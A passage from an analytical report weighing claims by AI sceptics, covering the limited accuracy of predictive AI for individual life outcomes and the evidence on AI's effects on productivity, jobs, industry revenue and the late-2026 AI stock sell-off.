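Finally, a good prediction can lead to a bad decision. In 2013 the insurer Allstate wanted to use AI to set prices in Maryland that would raise revenue without losing too many customers. The people facing the steepest increases were disproportionately over 62, possibly because older customers are less likely to shop around. If so, the model had predicted their behaviour correctly. Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory.

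These reasons support two different claims. Missing facts and chance events make predictions inaccurate, but the Allstate case would be just as objectionable if every prediction were right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that broad patterns can be useful, such as employed people repaying loans more often. Narayanan said of predictive AI in an interview with Princeton's engineering school, "It doesn't mean we should never use it". So "work" could mean predicting accurately or helping people make better decisions, and the evidence differs for each.

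### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from a contest that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers had collected the data through interviews, vocabulary tests and home visits when the children were born and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

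They had to predict six things about each family when the child was 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- whether the family had suffered an eviction
- how much material hardship it faced
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
- whether that carer had taken part in job training

The organisers released the answers for half the families so that contestants could train their models, and kept others back to score the entries. In 2017, 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many of them used machine learning.

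The organisers measured accuracy with R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average for everyone scores 0. Here is an invented example with four children whose average grade is 2.75 on the American scale, where 4 is the highest.

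| Child | Actual grade | Squared error of guessing 2.75 | Model's prediction | Model's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5625 | 2.7 | 0.49 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.0625 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.0625 | 2.9 | 0.01 |
| D | 3.5 | 0.5625 | 2.8 | 0.49 |
| Total | | 1.25 | | 1.00 |

R² is 1 − 1.00/1.25, or 0.2. The model correctly puts A below D, but its predictions give almost no indication of how far apart they are. Its typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than the error from guessing 2.75 every time, since √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

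The best entries in the Challenge did about this well on the two easiest outcomes, with an R² of 0.19 for grades and 0.23 for material hardship. On the other four, the best scores were between 0.03 and 0.06. With an R² of 0.05, the typical error is less than 3 per cent smaller than if you always guessed the average.

The organisers also built a simple model for comparison. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, plus the outcome itself, or a close proxy, measured at age nine. The model was only slightly worse than the best entry and beat many of the others. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that a more skilled team wouldn't have done much better with the same data.

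Other data might have helped, however. Only about 2,100 families were available for training, and roughly 73 per cent of the cells in the data file were empty, many because interviewers had skipped questions that didn't apply. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the contest therefore shows only that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor, not that lives are inherently unpredictable. Sara McLanahan, the sociologist whose data the contest used, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's public affairs school, that "either luck plays a major role in people's lives" or social scientists' theories "are missing some important variables".

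### Bella's father and Charles's basement

To find out which it was, some of the organisers interviewed 40 of the families (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They chose many whose children's grades had been far from the best model's prediction.

Bella had a happy, stable childhood until her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella's schoolwork got much worse. Charles attended an online school and normally worked upstairs, where his parents could watch him, but for one term he worked in the basement and played video games there. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he got 1.75. His mother banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. Both events happened after the age-nine survey, so it could not have recorded them.

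Other surprises were avoidable in principle. Lola did much better than the model predicted. Her mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better school. A survey could have asked about helpful neighbours if its designers had thought of it.

Lundberg and colleagues split prediction error into two parts: the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data, and the error in a model's estimate of their average outcome. Data on more people reduce only the second. Extra variables reduce the first but can increase the second, because there are more combinations to learn about. Even if all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no questions, they would have allowed 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model therefore has to treat most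 combinations as unimportant, without certainty about which ones are.

### More outcomes, more people, newer models

Models also predicted poorly on a wider set of outcomes than the Challenge's six, which might have been unusually hard. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to test 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

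A few outcomes were much more predictable. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes tend to stay the same or, like height, change steadily. Elaborate methods added little, with a median gain of 0.01 over a model with a single variable. The gain for height was much larger, but a model using only the child's sex and height at age nine nearly matched the best one.

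Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine learning methods and half of an already small sample. A Dutch contest tested whether far more data and newer methods would help. In the contest, described in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams could use government registers covering about six million people, with records going back to the 1990s on their work, income, education, housing and relatives.

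Out of 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The best model would have predicted a child for roughly 175 people, of whom 96 had one and 79 did not. It would have missed 54 people who had a child. Sivak and colleagues summarise such results in an F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The best register model scored 0.59, where 1 is perfect. Training it on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved its score.

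One of the losing entries was a version of life2vec, probably the most famous attempt to predict lives with modern AI. Savcisens and colleagues had introduced life2vec in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023). It is a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, but it processes sequences of life events, such as a new job or a diagnosis, instead of sequences of words. They trained it on Danish registers to predict whether people would die within the next four years. According to *ASCENDgpt* (2025), its predictions scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

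life2vec can therefore tell higher-risk people from lower-risk ones, but it is far from being able to predict who will die, and it didn't try to predict anyone's date of death. Death is also an unusual outcome, because age and illness are already strong indicators of risk. *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland is an accurate but unfair aging marker* describes another register model, which predicts whether people will die within a year, using data on 5.4 million Finns. The word "accurate" needs care even there, because only about 1 per cent of people die in a given year, so a program that predicted survival for everybody would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

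The life2vec approach had no advantage in predicting Dutch births. The adapted version and an LLM trained on life histories written out as text both scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method that combines many decision trees. The contest closed in October 2024, so it included no current frontier model, and a better model might find something these missed.

Asking people about their plans helped more than any of this. The best model using a survey of only 1,382 people whose outcomes were known scored 0.76. A simple formula based on whether and when people intended to have a child scored 0.64, and most of the submitted models failed to beat it. The survey had a higher share of new parents, which raises its scores, but the best survey model still did at least as well as the register-based models after correcting for this.

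Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best possible score by simulating a population in which everyone's intentions were known and fixed, leaving only chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. That score was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births come from failed contraception. Chance in reproduction therefore explains only part of the shortfall from a perfect score. The large remainder could come from missing information, imperfect methods, or luck elsewhere, such as in meeting a partner.

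LLMs have done better at predicting cognitive ability and education. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and the predictions compared well with those from genes and experts. This is good evidence that ordinary writing contains useful information that a table of survey answers leaves out. But an essay is a sample of the ability that schools reward, so predicting education from it is easier than predicting an eviction from a childhood interview.

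Narayanan was one of the Challenge's many co-authors, and Kapoor is a co-author of the Dutch paper. Withheld answers and open competition are good protection against bias, though, because any team with a better method could have proved them wrong.

### Why an election is easier than Bella

LLMs have made much faster progress at forecasting world events. In a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering "50 per cent" to every question. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which reviews this history, reports that in 2024 the combined forecasts of twelve LLMs were about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people.

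ForecastBench, a regularly updated test, compares models with the public and with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.25. In the first results, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the public 0.121. The best LLMs scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they couldn't.

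By November 2025, at least one system had closed that gap. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an LLM with an elaborate search for news and other evidence. Its results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', though the paper calls the benchmark relatively easy. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the best human forecasters are often wrong, so a system that matches them still can't reliably predict the future.

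This only slightly undermines the claim about predictive AI, because most of these questions differ from questions about individuals. Suppose each of a million voters independently has a 52 per cent chance of choosing candidate A. The best guess about any one voter will be wrong 48 per cent of the time, yet A's share of the vote will almost certainly be within 0.1 points of 52 per cent, because the voters' individual quirks cancel out. Elections still surprise people because real voters aren't independent, and a scandal can move many of them at once. But a prediction about one person doesn't benefit from averaging at all, so a single event, such as the death of Bella's father, can make it wrong.

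An election also comes with polls, betting markets and thousands of articles for an LLM to read, and forecasters can wait until a week before the vote. Nobody publishes polls about what a particular private individual will do in six years' time. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor use the same contrast to explain why they don't expect the steady improvement in weather forecasting to carry over to individual lives.

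### Compared with a human judge

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, accepts that predictive AI makes many mistakes. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, he objects that Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with perfection. Somebody has to decide who gets parole or the last intensive care bed, and if a formula doesn't, a tired person with prejudices usually will. Interviewers are swayed by clothes and nerves. People game them too, and a friend of Inzlicht's with perfect eyesight wore glasses to a job interview to look smarter.

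He can point to decades of research in which simple scoring rules beat people's overall impressions. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 40 per cent without any increase in crime. The estimate comes from past cases, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but it is still hard to reconcile with the view that such models are useless.

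Inzlicht also thinks an algorithm's biases are easier to correct than a person's. One American healthcare algorithm used patients' costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients cost less because they had poorer access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Researchers found the fault and largely removed it by changing what the algorithm predicted. Inzlicht doubts that anyone could correct a doctor's bias in the same way. He is probably right, though outsiders can only find such a fault if the owner lets them examine the algorithm.

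Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their book that the efficiency that makes automated decisions attractive also removes accountability. In one case, a model predicted that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care after 17 days, and her insurer stopped paying on schedule although she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walker. Scale matters too, because hiring software used by many employers can reject an applicant at all of them, while a prejudiced manager can reject her only once.

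They also suggest deciding some cases by lottery after an initial selection. Inzlicht finds this absurd for parole, and notes that any initial selection assumes some ability to predict. That is true, but it is compatible with using a lottery afterwards. A model may be able to identify plainly unsuitable applicants while its ranking of the rest is mostly noise, and choosing among the rest by lottery would at least avoid presenting that noise as prediction.

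Inzlicht's argument also supports simple formulas better than it supports AI. His example is a graduate admissions score that gives 25 per cent of the weight to grades and 15 per cent to likability, which anyone could calculate by hand. In the Challenge, predictions based on four variables were nearly as accurate as those based on thousands. A government that accepts his whole argument might still have no reason to buy an expensive machine learning system.

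### Accuracy and usefulness

Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim on human behaviour being hard to predict, which is a point about accuracy. Judged on accuracy, "does not work today" is **borne out** for most of the outcomes that researchers have tried to predict several years ahead. The exceptions are mainly stable traits and circumstances, along with death, for which age and illness are strong clues. "Will likely never work" is **open** because the forecast has no deadline. The evidence since 2024 favours it, because neither millions of extra records nor newer kinds of model improved predictions much in the Netherlands. But the estimated ceiling on predicting births is well above the best score so far, so better information could still bring large gains.

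As a claim about usefulness, it is only **partly borne out**, because an inaccurate model can still be useful. About 6 per cent of the Challenge's training families had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*. A hypothetical model could split families into a tenth with a 24 per cent risk of eviction and the rest with a 4 per cent risk. Its R² would be just 0.06, about as poor as the Challenge's best results on eviction. Yet the high-risk families would be six times as likely to be evicted as the others, and would account for 40 per cent of all evictions.

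That list would be useful to a charity that can afford to help one family in ten, but a landlord who used it to turn tenants away would be wrong about three families in four. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that most people whom crime-prediction tools label "high risk" don't commit another crime. That is a good reason not to jail someone because of the label, but a much weaker reason not to offer them help finding a job.

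The claim holds up best for products that their sellers have never shown to work. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no hiring-automation company that had published a peer-reviewed test of its predictions. Two had paid for outside audits, but the auditors could check only for racial and gender bias. The book points out that a random number generator would pass such an audit. Inzlicht's comparison with human judges can't be used to defend these products, because nobody outside the companies has the data to make it.

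## Economic effects and the investment bubble

Software that predicts badly can still sell well, and software that works well can still lose money, so the sceptics' claims about the economy need verdicts of their own. There are four main claims:

- *Productivity.* AI will add little to what the economy produces. Acemoglu and Johnson doubted in *Power and Progress* that automation would deliver much by itself, and a year later Acemoglu put a number on the doubt.
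- *Jobs.* AI will make work worse more than it will replace it. Bender and Hanna write that it is "threatening stable careers and replacing them with gig work".
- *Revenue.* Customers won't pay enough to support the industry. Marcus suggested this in 2023 and made related forecasts in *Taming Silicon Valley*.
- *The bubble.* Investors have paid too much for AI companies, and prices will collapse.

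Any of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, but the railways they paid for kept carrying passengers.

### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) estimates how much AI will add to total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises when an economy produces more with the same workers and machines, but not when firms just buy more machines.

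His method relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. The gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of the economy affected, multiplied by the average cost saving in that share. If baking made up 5 per cent of the economy and became 10 per cent cheaper, the economy would gain about 0.5 per cent. For AI, the calculation runs like this:

1. AI could do or speed up about 20 per cent of the tasks in the US economy, weighted by their value.
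2. Only about 23 per cent of those tasks will be worth handing to AI within ten years, given what it costs to set up. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
3. In two early studies, one of professional writing and one of customer support, AI saved about 40 and 14 per cent of the labour. The average is 27 per cent.
4. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4 per cent.
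5. The gain is 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over ten years.

That is less than 0.1 per cent a year. Acemoglu treats it as an upper limit, because the studies covered easy, well-defined tasks and AI will save less on hard ones. His lower estimate is about 0.55 per cent over a decade, with 5 per cent of tasks profitably automated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that he still defended this estimate in June 2026. GDP would rise by more, perhaps 1 to 1.5 per cent, because firms would also invest in new equipment.

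The formula is simple enough to rerun with other inputs. Only the top row of this table is Acemoglu's, and the others are illustrations.

| Share of tasks | Average saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.58% |
| 40% | 30% | 12% | 1.1% |

The result depends heavily on the 23 per cent in step 2, which is also the weakest input. Acemoglu took it from research by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision (software that interprets images). A bakery that wants a camera to inspect its loaves has to pay someone to build and train the system, which is seldom worthwhile for a single bakery. An LLM comes ready-made for a monthly fee, so the share of tasks worth automating with one is probably higher.

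The 20 per cent in step 1 is also out of date, because researchers rated the tasks when GPT-4 was new and no model could finish a day's programming. Progress in other occupations is harder to judge. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's review of research up to March 2026, describes a comparison of 43 tests for AI agents with the work Americans do. Computing and mathematics provide 7.6 per cent of jobs but dominate the tests. Legal work gets 0.3 per cent of the coverage, though people do about 70 per cent of that work on computers.

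Studies of the saving have had mixed results. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support cut radiologists' readings of breast scans by 44 per cent, and the screening found 29 per cent more cancers. Consultants with GPT-4 finished suitable tasks 25 per cent faster, but on a task beyond the model's abilities they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without it. A GPT-4 assistant for small businesses in Kenya had no clear average effect on profits. An average saving of 14 per cent is not obviously too low for 2024, but it may be too low for the agents of 2026.

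As early as 2024, in a column for Fortune, Acemoglu admitted to "a huge degree of uncertainty" and wrote that models might soon do far more than the 4.6 per cent of tasks in his estimate, or might transform science. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that his paper mentions such possibilities but leaves them out of its calculation, although faster research could matter more than cheaper office work. This is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes 0.66 per cent as a forecast of everything AI will do. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 make the omission look more serious, although a result such as a proof about prime numbers adds nothing to GDP until somebody finds a use for it.

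In January 2026, Anthropic's economists made a far higher estimate, that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after allowing for failed tasks and for bottlenecks elsewhere in a job (*AI Economics*, 2026). Even the adjusted range would add up to 7 to 13 per cent over ten years. They skip Acemoglu's step 2, reasoning that anyone who already uses Claude for a task must think it's worth using. People can be wrong about that, as the programmers in METR's first trial were. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude.

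### Output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that American output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It revised the rise to 2.4 per cent in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. Growth has averaged 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5 per cent average from 2007 to 2019 but close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

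Economists had been arguing since the winter about whether AI was contributing to productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford wrote in the *Financial Times* in February that AI's productivity gains were finally visible. Statisticians had just cut their estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026), while output had kept growing, so output per worker must have risen. Brynjolfsson put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm and that the growth might have come from spending on AI infrastructure.

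In the same month, the economist Torsten Slok found no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. An interview with Acemoglu titled *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026) appeared nine days after Brynjolfsson's article. In March, Jason Furman, a former doubter who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, came to agree with Brynjolfsson.

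National statistics can't settle this yet. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026) reported the first estimate of annualised third-quarter growth in November. A month later the estimate was 4.9 per cent. The yearly figure was revised from 2.1 to 2.4 per cent, and even that change is more than four times the yearly gain Acemoglu predicts, so nobody could detect his predicted gain in these data even if he were exactly right. A gain as large as Anthropic's 1.8 points ought to show up within a few years, but so would the effects of a wave of redundancies, a war or a change in interest rates, and the United States had both a war and a change in interest rates in 2026.

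### Why building a data centre proves nothing

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), the government had revised the figure upwards partly because businesses were investing so much in AI. GDP counts a data centre when a company builds it, whether or not it later does anything useful, so this growth alone doesn't show that AI is making the economy more productive.

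Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Statisticians add $10 billion of investment and subtract $6 billion of imports, so GDP is $4 billion higher that year, even if the company never uses the data centre. The other $6 billion counts towards the GDP of the countries that made the chips. South Korea's exports in November 2026 were more than double those of a year earlier, and chips account for a large share of the increase, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

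Investment can also raise output per hour without raising total factor productivity. A typist with a faster printer produces more pages an hour, but total factor productivity accounts for the cost of the printer, while output per hour does not. Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent and the 2.4 per cent above therefore aren't directly comparable.

Better evidence comes from the firms that use AI, and it is mixed. Imas describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but over 80 per cent said it had made no difference to their productivity or employment in the past three years. A study of more than 12,000 European firms estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 per cent. It matched the firms with similar American ones to try to isolate the effect of AI. Its data begin in 2019, so it covers more kinds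 of AI than chatbots.

A survey of about 750 American finance chiefs is harder to reconcile with Acemoglu's estimate. Sales per worker in 2025 implied gains from AI of about 0.8 per cent in finance and skilled services and 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. The finance chiefs expected these gains to roughly double in 2026. If they are right, two years of AI have already brought larger gains than he estimated for ten. But some of those sales may have been taken from competitors, which would leave the economy as a whole no better off.

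### Do organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation for why very capable models have had such modest effects. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed at which its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the abilities of models.

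Some arithmetic makes this plausible. An engineer might spend 30 per cent of her time writing code and the rest in meetings, reviews and conversations with customers. An AI that doubles her coding speed cuts her time per project to 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 of what it was, so she finishes about 18 per cent more projects. An AI that makes her ten times faster at coding raises the gain to 37 per cent. Even an AI that writes code instantly can't raise the gain above 43 per cent unless her employer changes the other 70 per cent of her job.

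Electrification is a historical precedent. Factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but many owners at first just put one big motor where the steam engine had been, according to the economic historian Paul David. The large gains came around the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings so that each machine had its own motor. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues argue that measured productivity can even fall during such a period, because firms are paying for training and reorganisation that the statistics don't count as investment. In one survey that Imas cites, only 36 per cent of workers felt properly trained to use AI.

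Acemoglu predicts similarly small gains for a different reason. He told Lichtenberg that current models perform badly at too much of real work, and that for very large gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI". Companies that have thoroughly reorganised themselves around AI could help test the two explanations, because Kapoor and his co-authors should expect big gains there, while Acemoglu should expect modest ones.

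The organisational explanation is harder to test, because a defender can attribute any delay to organisations and any sudden gain to an organisation that finally changed. Two observations would weaken it. The first is output jumping soon after a better model is released, at firms that changed nothing else. The shift between METR's two trials of programmers may be a mild example, though the evidence is thin and developers were also learning new habits. The second is an agent that can join a firm much as a new employee does, attending meetings and learning the firm's ways by itself. The firm would then need little reorganising, and the remaining limit would be the agent's abilities.

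Acemoglu's estimate covers the ten years to 2034, so it can't be scored yet. It will probably turn out too low, because models can now do more than its inputs assumed, and he allowed for that possibility. His wider claim that AI would not quickly transform productivity has held up so far, and was more accurate than predictions that GPT-4 would produce an economic boom by 2025.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

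Bender and Hanna's claim about jobs would come true if, for example, a publisher dismissed its salaried translators and paid freelancers by the page to correct a machine's drafts. Translation work would still exist, but it would be a worse job. Most research on AI and jobs instead measures how many people have jobs and what they earn, concentrating on "exposed" occupations, where AI could do many of the tasks.

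The most discussed study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which uses monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Imas summarises its results up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers held fairly steady. The declines were concentrated where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

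Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many firms stopped hiring for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began to rise early that year, months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors replied in February 2026 that exposed occupations are not the ones most sensitive to interest rates, and that in their strictest comparison the effect becomes statistically significant only from 2024. Imas finds the later date more believable because the models of 2022 weren't good enough to replace many workers.

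Résumés from 62 million Americans give some support to the later date. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger identified firms that had advertised for people to introduce generative AI. After a firm placed such an advertisement, its junior staff numbers fell compared with other firms, mainly because it hired fewer juniors, while its senior staff numbers hardly changed. Firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, so this isn't proof either.

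Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a different result in Denmark, where they linked surveys to official records for 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired as many young people as other workplaces did. About 8 per cent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, which is one of the few findings about the content of jobs. Users were also more likely to change occupation, and those who did moved into better-paid work. The Danish data mostly precede the agents of 2026.

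Bender and Hanna's claim remains unresolved. The Danish findings don't suggest that AI has made jobs worse, but none of these studies tracked whether salaried posts turned into piecework. If the American results hold up, the damage so far looks more like replacement than degradation, because firms are not hiring beginners. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job might say that AI has threatened a stable career, which is half of what Bender and Hanna predicted. The latest monthly figures are worrying but don't show the cause. US employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November 2026, while economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

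Acemoglu and Johnson's concern about who benefits has held up better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates that workers received 52.7 per cent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent and real hourly pay by 0.7 per cent. Workers' share has been falling on and off since about 2000, so AI can't fully explain the decline and may explain very little of it. But the figures fit the central argument of *Power and Progress*, that higher productivity doesn't automatically benefit most workers.

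### The revenue came, but the profits haven't

Marcus wrote in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (2023) that "the revenue isn't there yet, and might never come". Rumours then put generative AI's revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he called thousandfold growth "mighty speculative". He expected programmers and students to keep using it, along with marketers writing copy. He thought hallucinations would discourage other customers, and that OpenAI might struggle to justify a valuation of $29 billion.

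By the end of November 2026 OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If the whole industry's revenue was $500 million when Marcus wrote, one company has since reached about a hundred times that. Customers bought these products even though they still hallucinated, so he was wrong to think that they would wait for a fix. He also underestimated the market for coding tools. Cursor, which makes the code editor used in METR's trial, sold for $60 billion.

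In his essay he claims, more carefully, that generative AI probably won't make a trillion dollars a year unless someone fixes hallucination. OpenAI would have to grow twentyfold to reach that figure by itself. Its revenue had barely changed in the two months before December. On 4 December, Associated Press relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company was behind its own targets for the quarter.

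The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received, and "adjusted" losses usually leave out some costs, such as staff pay in shares. These totals don't show why OpenAI lost money. Each answer may cost more to produce than customers pay for it, which would be very hard to fix. Or the answers may be profitable, and OpenAI may be spending the proceeds, plus a lot of borrowed or invested money, on training the next model.

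In 2024 Marcus made four forecasts about the business of AI alongside the one about GPT-5 that the section on scaling covers. They have done well:

| Forecast | By late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will struggle to put GPT-4 and GPT-5 into extensive daily use | Most firms use AI, but executives in a large survey averaged 1.5 hours a week | Partly borne out |
| Competition will grow | Eight companies had models close to the best | Borne out |
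| Profit margins will be thin | OpenAI was spending twice what it earned | Borne out for OpenAI |
| OpenAI's profits won't justify a valuation of $86 billion | It had no profits | Borne out so far |

Events have overtaken the claim that the revenue will never come, but the claim that it won't cover the costs is still open. Marcus's essay was mostly about revenue and his later forecasts were mostly about profit, so the later forecasts have held up better.

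### A forecaster who kept predicting collapse

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and podcaster who runs a public relations firm, has made much bolder financial forecasts than any of the eight books. Luu checked a number of them in 2026 in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu scored talks and blog posts, not a book, so the results are not direct evidence about Marcus or about Bender and Hanna.

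In November 2024 Zitron said of Meta that "it's kind of a dying company", and that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared this with their accounts:

| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion | $403 billion | 23% |
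| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | 18% |

Zitron also thought Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive deserved to lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. He saw no realistic buyer for Cursor. In 2024 he said that AI's hallucination problem would not improve any further, which would have kept AI at that year's level.

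Luu's scathing assessment of Zitron relies on a method with some weaknesses. ChatGPT listed the predictions, and Luu then read the linked posts and dropped any prediction that was untestable or too obvious to count. For example, Luu dropped Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but Luu gives no credit for this because any company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. That's reasonable, but leaving out safe predictions makes a forecaster's record look worse. The striking misses still count, and Zitron had stated several of them with total confidence.

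He wrongly concluded that Meta was dying because an outside firm estimated that fewer people were visiting Facebook. He did not use the revenue and profit figures that Meta publishes every quarter. Optimists make the same sort of error. In 2022, Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists and rated 7 per cent of Ray Kurzweil's as correct, while Kurzweil claims to be right 86 per cent of the time.

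### What happened in November 2026

A bubble exists when investors pay far more for a company than its future profits could justify, usually because they expect to sell at a still higher price. Bender and Hanna wrote in late 2024 that they seemed to be at "the height of the AI hype bubble", and complained that start-ups were attracting fortunes with no clear way of making money. Venture capitalists had put $27.1 billion into AI in a single quarter that year, nearly half of everything they invested. But late 2024 was not the height, as AI shares kept climbing, with interruptions, for almost two more years.

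The first sharp drop in AI stocks followed midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Prices had almost recovered within a week (Associated Press, 2026, *AI stocks rebound, and Wall Street nearly returns to where it was*). A longer slide came next, and *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) covers its worst day. The table tracks the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI.

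| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | The S&P 500 and Nvidia reach record highs |
| 5 November | The S&P 500 falls 4.4% |
| 11 November | The S&P 500 is nearly back to its level before that fall |
| 20 November | The S&P 500 falls 3.7%, to more than 10% below its record; Nvidia falls 13.8% |
| 1 December | The S&P 500 is 5.3% below its record; Nvidia is about 34% below |
| 4 December | Nvidia falls about 8% more, after the report on OpenAI's missed targets |

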